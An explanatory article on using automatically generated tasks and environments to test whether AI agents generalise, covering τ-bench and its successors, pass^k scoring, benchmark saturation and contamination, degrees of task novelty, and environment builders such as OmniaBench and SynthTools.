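# Automatically Generated Agent Tasks as a Test of Generalisation

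## What a generated agent task is and why fixed test suites fall short

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. A tool is a function in a program, such as one that looks up a customer or cancels an order. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking each attempt. Most benchmarks give every agent the same list of tasks. Automatic task generation replaces the list with a program, or a chain of language-model calls, that produces new tasks whenever a tester wants them. The purpose is to test generalisation, which means whether an agent that does well on tasks its developers could prepare for also does well on tasks they could not prepare for.

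### Environments and state

An agent's environment consists of the program, data and tools it acts on. Some of the agent's actions change the environment's state, which for a customer-service agent is mostly the contents of a database. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state after an action, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward. Partial observability matters most for task design. The agent sees only the database records it has looked up and what the customer has told it, and it has to choose its next action from that history alone.

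### The parts of a task

Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, created the τ-bench family of benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on retail and airline customer service, with a second language model, the user simulator, playing the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom environment. It is small, with four customers, nine phone lines and 13 tools for the agent, but the simulated customer also has tools, which operate a simulated phone. A program generated the telecom tasks, and Barres and colleagues print one in full.

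A customer called John Smith has had "No Service" on his phone for some hours. The user simulator receives an instruction with his name and number, the reason for his call, an order to show mild frustration if the first fix fails, and the condition under which he will count the problem as solved, which is a signal in the status bar. Three function calls create the starting state by entering his details, turning airplane mode on and unseating the SIM card. The reference solution, a stored series of tool calls known to complete the task, has two steps on the customer's phone, which are to turn airplane mode off and reseat the SIM card. The verifier, which decides whether an attempt succeeded, checks only that the phone's service status is "connected". The descriptive data consists of an identifier that names the two faults and a line on what the task is for.

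The agent has its tools, a written policy for the desk, and what the customer tells it, but receives none of this file. In the conversation that Barres and colleagues reproduce, the agent finds the account, has the customer switch airplane mode off, learns there is still no signal, and only then gets to the SIM card. It would have failed the task if it had stopped after the first repair.

This is final-state marking, in which the verifier checks the environment's final state and ignores how the agent reached it. The telecom tasks check particular facts about the phone, while the original τ-bench compares the whole database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) describe the target as the state that the reference solution produces, so any other series of calls that leads to an equivalent state also counts.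 The alternative is to mark the calls themselves. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a conversation passes only if it contains every reference call, with the right arguments and the same outputs. This is stricter and can fail an agent that found a different but valid solution. Final-state marking can instead be too lenient, because it misses anything that leaves no trace in the state. Yao and colleagues warn that a matching end state in τ-bench may be necessary for success but not sufficient, and verifiers have other faults too.

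### A library desk

An invented library desk will serve as the example from here on. It has five tools: `find_member`, `find_book`, `list_loans`, `return_book` and `lend_book`. Its only rule is that a member may have at most two books on loan at a time. Ana already has two, one of them overdue, and she asks to borrow *Emma*.

| Part | Ana's task |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Ana would like to borrow *Emma*. If she must, she will hand back the book that is overdue. |
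| Starting state | Ana is member M1. She holds *Dracula* (copy B1, overdue) and *Middlemarch* (copy B2, not yet due). *Emma* (copy B3) is on the shelf. |
| Reference solution | `find_member("Ana")`, `list_loans(M1)`, `find_book("Emma")`, `return_book(B1)`, `lend_book(M1, B3)` |
| Verifier | At the end Ana holds *Middlemarch* and *Emma*, *Dracula* is on the shelf, and every other record is as it was. |
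| Descriptive data | Kind of task: borrowing at the limit. Five calls, two of which change the state. |

Ana does not mention that she is at her limit, and may not know it. The agent has to find that out from `list_loans`, which also gives the status of each loan. The agent could look up *Emma* before Ana and still pass, because the final state would be the same. If it took back *Middlemarch*, Ana would have *Emma* and be within her limit, but her second book would be the wrong one, and the comparison of databases would show the error. An agent that declined because Ana already has two books would also fail, since it would leave the state unchanged.

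A task's tool sequence is the ordered list of tool names in its reference solution, without their arguments. If Ben holds two books and wants *Persuasion* on the same terms, his task has different records but the same tool sequence, so an agent that can serve Ana has little new to do.

### Scoring repeated attempts

Language models are partly random, so an agent may succeed with Ana on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Testers therefore run each task several times. The commonest score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over the attempts. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the share solved in every one of k attempts. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

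pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of picking b things out of a. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

If an agent tries Ana's task four times and succeeds three times, its pass@1 is 3/4. Of the six ways to pick two of the four attempts, three contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. By the same count, pass^3 is 1/4 and pass^4 is 0. Pass@k is a much more lenient measure than pass^k because it is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here pass@2 is already 1.

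Agents with the same pass@1 can have different pass^k scores. Suppose two agents attempt each of four tasks four times. The first solves three of the tasks every time and the fourth never, while the second solves each task three times out of four. Both have a pass@1 of 0.75, but pass^4 is 0.75 for the first agent and 0 for the second. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the τ²-bench tasks to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency as pass^k divided by pass@1, where 1 means complete consistency. At k = 3, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.33.

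### Why a high score on a fixed suite is weak evidence

The telecom tasks were hard in June 2025, when Barres and colleagues reported a pass@1 of 34% for GPT-4.1 and 49% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In late November 2026, the top scores in the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* table kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, were 99.1% for both JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at its maximum setting, and 98.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash. With 114 tasks in the suite, 99.1% is about one failure per run. GLM-4.7-Flash is older and lighter than GLM-5.2, but scored lower by only a third of one task.

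This is saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the point where the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the gap is small relative to its standard error. To be cautious, the paper calculates the standard error as if a suite of n tasks had only √n. The formula gives more than 0.99 for the three telecom scores above, using the top three scores instead of the top five. Of the 60 text benchmarks the paper examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher. Age and a small number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

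Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. But the tester then knows only that the models have mastered those 114 tasks, and can't use them to measure ability beyond that. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom tasks in its composite index with a banking set from Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the successor released that March, because it wanted harder tasks to better separate the leading models. Artificial Analysis soon dropped the banking set too. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1 lists nine tests, none of which is a version of τ-bench.

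Keren and colleagues generated new tasks for the same three desks, with the same tools and policies, and ran agents on both the new tasks and a corrected version of the old ones. With Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 0.72 on the old airline tasks, but on the new ones Claude scored 0.64 and Gemini 0.34. At the telecom desk, Gemini led 0.90 to 0.81 on the old tasks but trailed 0.55 to 0.72 on the new. Both models have since been superseded, but nobody could have predicted these differences from the original scores.

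Keren and colleagues deliberately made their tasks harder, with longer tool sequences, less helpful customers and misleading records. The falls in score therefore reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, and do not cleanly measure generalisation. The narrow range of the old tasks probably explains part of the falls. The 50 old airline tasks have only 30 distinct reference tool sequences, averaging fewer than three calls, while the 50 new ones have 50, averaging more than eleven.

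Fixed suites also leak into training data. Barres and colleagues published their code and data, as good practice requires, so a model trained on text from the web may have read that John Smith's SIM card is loose. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, increasingly reflected exposure in training to the software projects it draws on, more than general coding ability. Such exposure can also help an agent pass faulty tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because the rest had problems such as wrong answer keys or keys that contradicted the desk's policy. An agent can pass a task with a wrong key only by reproducing the error, so a very high score on the uncorrected set would be grounds for suspicion.

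Even if a suite never leaks, developers can tune an agent to it. They know the desks, the tools and the style of request, and can train on thousands of similar conversations. Barres and colleagues mention one such project, APIGen-MT, which generates chains of dependent tool calls and simulated conversations around them to fine-tune agents for τ-bench. This is honest and may well make the agents better at customer service, but it makes their scores harder to interpret. An agent trained on a thousand variants of Ana's request might learn to take back the overdue book and lend the new one, in that order, whoever is asking. It would get full marks on every variant, but would also take a book from a member who held only one and didn't need to return it.

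Keeping test questions private is an obvious way to prevent leaks, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its September index revision "to prevent gaming". But Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones. They had only four private benchmarks to compare, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that developers can tune to a format without seeing the questions.

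Their data also suggest that generating tasks does not solve the problem by itself. The 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the 46 others. The telecom suite, which went from 49% to 99% in under a year and a half, was also generated. Barres and colleagues' program can produce 2,285 tasks, but they published a sample of 114, so the suite became as fixed as a handwritten one. According to *SEATauBench*, the latest τ-bench release corrected the retail and airline tasks but left the telecom tasks unchanged. A generator helps only if testers keep using it and the new tasks differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters.

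### New tasks, new environments, and what they are for

Keren and colleagues generate new tasks inside an existing environment. At the library, this would mean keeping the same five tools and the two-book limit but changing the members, requests and tool sequences. An agent that does well has shown that it can handle unfamiliar tasks in a familiar environment. Other generators also build the environment, such as a hotel reception with records, tools and rules the agent has never seen. Li and colleagues describe a progression in this work from environments built around given tasks, to environments modelled on real-world systems, to environments built from scratch. The telecom desk falls somewhere in between, since language models drafted its database, tools and policy and people then corrected them. A new environment supports a broader conclusion than a new task does, although both vary in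 how novel they are, and it takes more work to get right.

The same methods can generate tasks for training agents or for testing them, and papers do not always separate these purposes in their claims. Much of the work on generated tasks, including APIGen-MT, is meant for training, while Keren and colleagues built theirs for evaluation. A training set with some unsolvable tasks may still produce a better agent, but in a test every unsolvable task unfairly lowers the agent's score. A test also needs tasks that the agent's developers have not trained on, and a set that meets this condition one month can fail it the next. Keren and colleagues suggest that future work could use their method to produce training data too. An agent trained on that data would need a different test, because it would already have trained on the kind of environment that was meant to be new to it.

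## Deciding in what respect the test tasks must be new

ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, has an official test set labelled "unseen". In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, on the training set. It scored 94.1% on the test set, compared with 89.6% for a rule-based expert. But ALFWorld has only six types of task, such as cleaning or heating an object, and both sets contain the same types. Ferraz and colleagues therefore made their own split, training on the easier types and testing on the harder ones as well. Qwen 2.5-7B then scored 86.3% on new tasks of the easier types and 21.3% on the harder types. Ministral 3-8B, another small model, scored 98.6% and 34.4%.

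Difficulty explains some of the fall, since Ministral solved 8% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones before fine-tuning. Even so, anyone who knew only the 94.1% figure would have badly misjudged how well the agent would handle a new kind of chore.

Claims of generality can be just as loose. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three agents whose developers all claimed that they generalise. One picks up and opens things in various indoor settings, another works both indoors and outdoors, and the third does web tasks across travel, information and shopping sites. Nobody can say which generalises best until the developers state the scope of each claim.

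### Degrees of novelty

Suppose a developer has trained the library agent on thousands of tasks like Ana's, all made from one template. The smallest change a tester can make is to keep the template and change the values in it. For example, Ben might ask for *Persuasion*, or Ana might use slang to ask for *Emma*. All the tasks that one template can produce form a task family. An agent that passes new tasks from a family it was trained on has shown that it didn't just memorise names and copy numbers.

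Tasks that combine known tools in new ways are a harder test. For example, Carla has finished with *Emma* and wants the library desk to lend it to her brother Dev, who has one other book out. The agent must look up both members, check that Dev is below the borrowing limit, take the book back from Carla and lend it to him. It has used all of these tools before, but never for two members in one task. The tasks that Keren and colleagues generated for the airline desk were new in this way.

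New tools and interfaces can differ from the old ones in anything from their names to what they let the agent do. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tried many variations on simple map queries and calculations. They replaced tool names with random identifiers, returned results as text logs instead of structured data, and added a tool that did the work of several others. They also reversed dependencies, so that a tool that used to come first now needed the output of the tool that used to follow it. At the library, renaming `find_member` to `patron_search` would change only a name. Replacing `return_book` and `lend_book` with a single `exchange_book` would make the old tool sequence impossible. A `reserve_book` tool would be new in a stronger sense, because it would let the agent do something that none of the old tools could.

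A new domain changes the tools, records and requests together, as when the library agent is moved to a hotel reception. How new the tasks are depends on whether they require different steps. If guests may hold at most two bookings, and a guest cancels one to make another, the task has the same structure as Ana's. Lv and colleagues deliberately kept the chain of steps the same in their domain test, which moved from address queries to medical registration. If the hotel agent must also compare dates and take deposits, its tasks require steps that the library tasks did not.

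When the rules change, a task can look the same but have a different right answer. Say the library raises its limit to three and puts this in the agent's written policy. Ana asks for *Emma* in the same words as before, offering to return the overdue book if she must. She no longer has to, so the agent should lend her *Emma* and let her keep *Dracula*. An agent that repeats the sequence it learned will fail. Lv and colleagues made this kind of change to a tool that multiplied a value by 0.5, rewriting its description so that the factor was 0.1. Their fine-tuned agents lost accuracy under most of their changes, to varying degrees.

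Zhang and colleagues rank novelty by difficulty, from new instructions through new tasks and environments to new domains. This ranking is handy but can mislead, since an agent might cope with an entirely new environment, such as a hotel, yet fail when one rule changes in a familiar one, such as a library. It is safer to list each respect in which a test is new. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *DIVE* for a model they had trained on generated tasks, labelling each benchmark by which of five things differed from the training data: the task distribution, the pool of tools, the particular set of tools on offer, the protocol for calling them, and whether the environment had a state that the agent could change. GAIA, a set of research questions, differed in two of these respects, and MedAgentBench, in which the agent works with patient records, differed in all five.

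Such labels depend on the agent being tested. *WebArena* (2023), a set of 812 tasks on working copies of popular kinds of website, is a general test for most web agents. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), it is the familiar test because the training data came from the same sites, and tasks on other platforms are the unfamiliar ones. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also separates what is new to a system from what is new to its developer. A task may be absent from an agent's training data even though the developer had it in mind when writing the agent's prompt and code.

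### The generalisation gap

Once a tester has decided what should be new, the natural measure is the generalisation gap:

gap = mean score on familiar tasks − mean score on held-out tasks.

If the library agent passes 90% of familiar tasks and 65% of held-out ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. "Familiar" needs care here, because it could mean the very tasks the agent trained on or fresh tasks from the same families. Starting from the training tasks adds two losses together:

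The difference between an agent's score on its training tasks and its score on held-out task families is the sum of two differences. The first is between its scores on the training tasks and on fresh tasks from the same families, and the second is between its scores on those fresh tasks and on the held-out families.

The first term on the right measures how far the agent had memorised particular tasks, and the second measures how much its score drops when the kind of task changes. Ferraz and colleagues used fresh tasks to score the easy types, so Ministral's gap of 64 points comes entirely from the second term.

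The score gap between the two task sets means little unless the tester holds everything else constant. The agent should have the same model, prompt, tool budget and number of attempts on both sets, with the same user simulator playing the customer and an equally strict verifier. The tasks should also be equally hard apart from the change under study. This last condition is the hardest to meet. If Carla's task needs more calls than Ana's, and Carla is also vaguer about what she wants, a lower score on her task can't be attributed to the new combination of tools. The ALFWorld split doesn't meet this condition, because its held-out task types were chosen to be harder.

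An agent can have a small gap and still perform poorly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which defines the gap in the same way for agents that learn from rewards, points out that an agent acting at random would probably have a gap of zero. Similarly, an agent that scores 62% on familiar tasks and 60% on held-out ones has a much smaller gap than one that scores 95% and 70%, but is worse at both. The survey recommends judging agents first by their test scores, and using the gap to break ties or where a user particularly needs assurance that performance won't drop after deployment. A report should at least give both scores as well as the difference.

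### Matching the hold-out to the claim

How new the held-out tasks need to be depends on what the tester wants to claim. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from its training tasks. They distinguish four levels of generality:

- A distribution-specific benchmark covers one kind of task under fixed conditions, such as American grade-school maths problems. Fresh samples of the same kind are enough.
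- A task-specific benchmark also covers one kind of task, such as booking a flight, but allows for changes in conditions, as when an airline redesigns its website. It needs samples from outside the training distribution.
- A domain-general benchmark is supposed to measure any task in a domain, such as web browsing, so it must hold out whole kinds of task.
- A general-purpose benchmark spans domains as different as browsing and robotics, and must hold out whole domains. Kapoor and colleagues are unsure whether anyone needs such a benchmark, since combining several domain-general ones might do the job better.

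Kapoor and colleagues examined 33 agent benchmarks and found that only eight had a suitable hold-out. These were one of the two distribution-specific benchmarks, four of the ten task-specific ones, three of the 18 domain-general ones and none of the three general-purpose ones. The count was generous, because it included benchmarks whose developers had only said that they intended to add a hold-out. In many cases, Kapoor and colleagues had to guess which level of generality the developers had in mind.

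Kapoor and colleagues' main example is WebArena. In 2023 GPT-4 solved 14% of its tasks and people solved 78%. When they looked at the leaderboard, an agent called STeP led with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next. Its developers had written procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For instance, several tasks on WebArena's copy of Reddit involve going to a user's profile, which STeP did by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. That works until the site changes its addresses. An agent may rely on dozens of such procedures in one task. If each has an independent 2% chance of breaking after a redesign, the chance that 24 of them all still work is only about 62%.

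WebArena should test agents on sites that have changed if it is a task-specific benchmark, or on new sites with new tasks if it is domain-general, but it did neither. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP's accuracy to be drastically lower on new sites. They did not measure this, but it is hard to see how one site's address format could help on another. They hold benchmark developers responsible, because it is much easier to design a test without shortcuts than to check every agent for them. They don't blame STeP's developers, who had set out to build procedures for tasks known in advance. They accept that no benchmark can cover every possible change, and ask benchmark developers to work out which changes are most likely.

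### Procgen and the number of training levels

Researchers generated separate training and test sets before language-model agents existed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. A number called a seed determines each level's layout, appearance and starting positions. The agents were neural networks that learned each game from scratch, by trial and error, using images of the screen.

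Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, then tested them on levels they had never played. In almost all cases the agents strongly overfitted to small training sets, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number improved even the training scores. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains a natural progression from easier to harder levels, which helps the agent learn.

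Another experiment by Cobbe and colleagues shows that good results on a fixed list of tasks can be misleading. They trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, where completing a level led to the next and any failure ended the game. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers put levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

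Running the full range of training sets took too much computation for routine use, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended training on 500 levels, or 200 in an easier version, and testing on the full distribution. They warned that the gap was small in some games only because the agents did badly on both training and test levels. A 2020 competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), used Procgen to compare learning methods. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reported significant gaps in all 16 games for standard algorithms.

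Procgen tests only the lowest degree of novelty. Its training and test levels come from the same distribution, and each game keeps the same controls and rules, so a new level is like Ben asking for *Persuasion*. The figure of 10,000 levels comes from small networks that began with no knowledge, so we can't use it to estimate how many library tasks a language model would need. Its method has lasted. The experimenter fixes exactly what the agent may practise on, then varies the amount.

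### Why language models are different

That method depends on a complete record of the agent's training. A language model has trained on a vast amount of text before anyone gives it a library task, and its developer seldom publishes that text. So even when a tester has just generated a task, they may not know whether the model has trained on many similar ones.

Olmo 3 is an exception, because its developers released its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the earlier training text for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions. Learning to solve a semantic duplicate is enough to solve the test question, even if the two share no wording. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of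 the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single standard filter for removing test questions from training data caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together caught 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half without duplicates. At a duplication rate they estimated to be realistic, about four items in 10,000, the gain on the second half was still 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned to answer MuSR's type of question rather than to reason better in general. This comparison is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark throughout.

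The second half of MuSR was a proper test set by Procgen's standard, with new questions from the same distribution, but the model did better on it because of what it had learned from the first half. The same could easily happen with agent tasks, especially those set in shops, airlines and libraries, which are common subjects on the web. A model that has trained on both the "familiar" and the "held-out" tasks may show no gap between them, which the tester would mistake for generalisation.

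One response is to measure novelty only against training that the experimenter controls. Ferraz, Lv and Chen, each with colleagues, did this by fine-tuning a public model on known tasks. The gap in performance between known and new tasks then shows how far the effects of fine-tuning carry over, but not what the model knew beforehand. Testers of a commercial model usually don't know what it was fine-tuned on or what it knew before that, so they can only make the tasks different in ways that are unlikely to be familiar to any model. Invented rules are useful for this. For example, many libraries limit members to three books, but few limit them to the number they returned last month. A rule like that is probably new to the model, unless its developer has trained it on the output of a similar generator.

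### Generating tasks that stay close to the originals

Sometimes a tester wants as little novelty as possible. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes a generator for ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid has three pink rectangles on a cyan background, some of them with holes. In the second grid, each rectangle has a green border and the holes are yellow. For each of the 400 training puzzles, Moffitt wrote a function that picks random values, such as the positions and sizes of the rectangles, and draws both grids. With the right settings, the functions also reproduce every original example, which guards against accidentally making a puzzle narrower, for instance by never drawing a rectangle with a hole.

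An earlier generator, RE-ARC, varies the same puzzles more. In this one, it changes the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid. Moffitt took 108 programs from another project, written to solve the original puzzles, and ran them on examples from both generators. All 108 passed on ARC-GEN's examples, but only four passed on RE-ARC's. The original examples had only pink rectangles, so a program that looks for pink is a correct solution to the puzzle as set. RE-ARC's examples require a more general solution than the programs were written to provide, so it would be unfair to say that the other 104 failed to generalise.

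The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, where contestants wrote the shortest program they could for each puzzle, used Moffitt's generator. A contestant could have cheated by storing the answers to the handful of original examples. The organisers therefore ran every program on hundreds of generated examples per puzzle, and a program that stored the answers to all of them would have been far too long to win.

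A test of this kind can show that a program applies a rule rather than recalling answers, but not that it could work out a rule it has never met, because the 400 rules are unchanged. In the library example, a generator that changed only names, titles and copy numbers would expose an agent that always takes back copy B1, but would still pass one that takes back an overdue book from everyone.

The table below gives the hold-out that each claim would need, assuming that the agent has trained only on tasks like Ana's.

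| Claim about the agent | Level of generality | What the test must hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can handle more requests of a known kind | Distribution-specific | Fresh values and wording in known templates | Ben asks for *Persuasion* |
| It keeps working when the software changes | Task-specific | Known requests with renamed, merged or reformatted tools | `exchange_book` replaces two tools |
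| It follows the rules it is given, even when they change | Task-specific | Known requests under rules that change the right answer | The limit rises to three, so Ana can keep *Dracula* |
| It can handle any request at this desk | Domain-general, with the desk as the domain | Whole task families, with tool sequences absent from training | Carla passes *Emma* to Dev |
| It can work at a service desk it has never seen | Domain-general, with customer service as the domain | Whole environments, with their own tools, records and rules | A hotel reception that takes deposits |
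| It can do useful work in any field | General-purpose | Whole domains | Repairing software, or analysing scientific data |

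## Building the tools and environments

Testing an agent in a customer-service domain it has never seen requires a new domain, with working tools and records for them to act on. Building one by hand is slow, and τ²-bench has only three. Language models can now write nearly all of the code, but the steps are the same as for building any small piece of business software.

### From a description to a program

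Suppose the builder of the library desk starts with a one-line description, "a desk where members borrow and return books". The builder first lists the entities, which are the things the desk keeps records of, and the rules that govern them. The entities are members, copies of books, and loans. One rule is the two-book limit. Another, so obvious that nobody would write it in a policy, is that a copy can't be on loan to two people at once.

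The builder has to decide whether each rule goes in the code or in the agent's written policy. The rule against lending a copy that is already out belongs in the code. The two-loan limit could go in either. If `lend_book` refuses a third loan, an agent that forgets the limit gets an error message and can recover. If the limit appears only in the policy, the tool will lend Ana a third book, and the agent will fail when the verifier compares the final state with the target. The second design is a stricter test of whether the agent follows instructions.

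The next step is to build the database and the tools. The library needs three tables, for members, copies and loans, and each row in the loans table points to one member and one copy. Each tool consists of code that reads or changes these tables and a schema that the agent reads. The schema gives the tool's name, what it does, the type of each argument and what it returns. The code and the schema must match. If the schema for `lend_book` specifies a member's name but the code requires a number, every call will fail, however good the agent is.

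The tables then need starting data, such as Ana's two loans and the copy of *Emma* on the shelf. Adding a few dozen other members and books would make the agent search for the right ones. The data must not contain the loan of *Emma*, because creating it is the agent's job.

Finally, the builder needs a way to reset the environment before each attempt. The reset has to restore the date as well as the tables, because the date determines which books are overdue. At the moment *Dracula* is overdue and *Middlemarch* is not. If the program reads the date from the computer's clock, both will be overdue in a few weeks, and it will no longer be clear which one Ana means when she offers to hand back "the book that is overdue".

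### OmniaBench

In *OmniaBench*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) went through these steps for 354 narrow domains, grouped into 90 broad ones. They began by cataloguing what people use software for. They drew 22 broad and 101 narrow consumer domains from app stores, and 38 broad and 186 narrow business domains from industry classifications and GDPval, a set of professional tasks. The other 30 broad and 67 narrow domains cover work that employees do in most industries.

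For each narrow domain, a web-browsing agent gathered information about real applications, their functions and how people work with them, and people then refined it. The pipeline used a language model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to build the environments from this material. It identified the entities, their attributes and the rules, and turned them into a Python class. A class is a template from which a program can create separate objects, so each attempt can have its own clean copy of the environment. The pipeline then added tools for looking up information and changing the state, along with the tools' schemas and the starting data. For tasks with files or code, Shen and colleagues gave the agent access to an isolated workspace through the same kind of tool, so it calls a file operation just as it would call a database query.

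One of the environments is a law firm's case-management system, with tables for cases, clients, attorneys, documents and document versions. In one task the agent must check who is involved in a personal injury case, confirm that an investigation memo is still the current version, review the chain of evidence and add a new item to it. The starting data include an evidence link that points back to itself, which the agent is supposed to notice and report. In the run that Shen and colleagues reproduce, the agent tried to save the new item under a number already in use. The save failed because the builders had written a rule against duplicate numbers into the code, and the agent then succeeded with the next number.

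These environments are much bigger than the library. In the harder of the two published sets, a task comes with 59 tools, 14 tables and 125 records on average. The tasks themselves come from four routes:

| Route | Kind of task | Full set | Challenging set | Highest score, June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | A conversation that requires a chain of dependent tool calls | 1,102 | 354 | Claude Sonnet 5, 57.3% |
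| DAG-S | A similar chain, with the whole request given at the start | 222 | 200 | GLM-5.2, 69.0% |
| Solver | Selecting, scheduling or allocating under constraints | 60 | 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.0% |
| Program | A procedure with branches and loops | 47 | 30 | Qwen3.7-Max, 66.7% |

The generator samples its chains from a directed acyclic graph (DAG) that shows which tools need the output of which others. Human annotators reviewed the environments, tasks and marking criteria to find tasks that were unsolvable, inconsistent or ambiguous. Shen and colleagues do not report how many tasks were rejected. For the challenging set, they kept the DAG task with the longest chain in each narrow domain and most of the tasks from the other routes.

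Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall pass@1 on the challenging set, at 58.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 57.1%, GLM-5.2 at 56.8% and GPT-5.5 at 56.5%. The order of these four means little, because the gap between first and fourth is only two percentage points, or 13 of 644 tasks. When Shen and colleagues ran two other models repeatedly, the scores had standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.7 points. The developers of the top four have since released newer models.

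The mix of routes matters more. A different model leads on each route, and GLM-5.2, the best on DAG-S, solved only 27% of the Solver tasks. DAG tasks make up more than half of the set, so they dominate the overall score. If the four routes counted equally, GLM-5.2 would drop from third place to seventh. That ranking would be noisy too, because the Solver and Program sets are small, but the drop shows how much an overall score depends on the builder's choice of tasks.

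OmniaBench covers far more domains than earlier agent benchmarks, but one model wrote all of its environments, and every tool uses the same calling format. An agent that does well in both the law firm and a password manager has handled very different records and rules, but not an unfamiliar kind of interface.

### Other ways to get an environment

Shen and colleagues built each environment first and then looked for tasks in it. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order in a pipeline called Agent World Model. A language model generated 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, from 100 popular domain names, and then wrote ten tasks for each. For each scenario, it designed a database with only the tables those tasks needed, filled it with sample records, and wrote the tools. The average environment has 35 tools, 129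 records and about 2,000 lines of code.

Building a hundred environments with GPT-5 cost only about $57. Designing the tool schemas accounted for $24 of this, more than any other step. More than 85% of the pieces of code ran on the first attempt. When one crashed, the pipeline sent the error message back to the model for correction, up to five times.

Putting tasks first ensures that every tool has a use. But the environment may not support tasks that nobody thought of at the start, which is a drawback for a tester. A library built around Ana's and Ben's requests would have no tool for reservations or fines. Wang and colleagues also accepted errors of up to 10% at each stage to save money. Their environments were for training, where such faults do less harm than in a test.

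Both of these projects run their tools as code. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates its tools with a language model. Its pipeline divides a field into subfields, then tasks, then tools. For example, it goes from financial trading to options strategies, to calculating implied volatility, to a Black–Scholes calculator, which prices options. Each tool is only a specification of its parameters, error messages and outputs. When an agent calls the tool, the language model reads the specification and a summary of the current state, checks that the call is valid, and makes up the response. This makes new tools very easy to add. Castellani and colleagues generated 5,900 across 100 fields, and expected to discard about a fifth as duplicates or as too error-prone.

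The model's responses were correct in 97% of 698 test calls. Castellani and colleagues also had it imitate 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are real code, and its results matched the real ones in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. In one mismatch, the model's output was that the sender or receiver of a message did not exist, while the real code's output was that the inbox was full.

That is good for a single call, but errors add up over a long task. One of their tasks, processing the return of a pair of running shoes, takes 19 calls. If each response had an independent 94% chance of being right, all 19 would be right only 31% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the test calls were designed to cause errors, and a second model can check responses and request a retry. Even so, when an agent fails such a task, someone has to read the log to find out whether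 the agent or the tool caused the failure.

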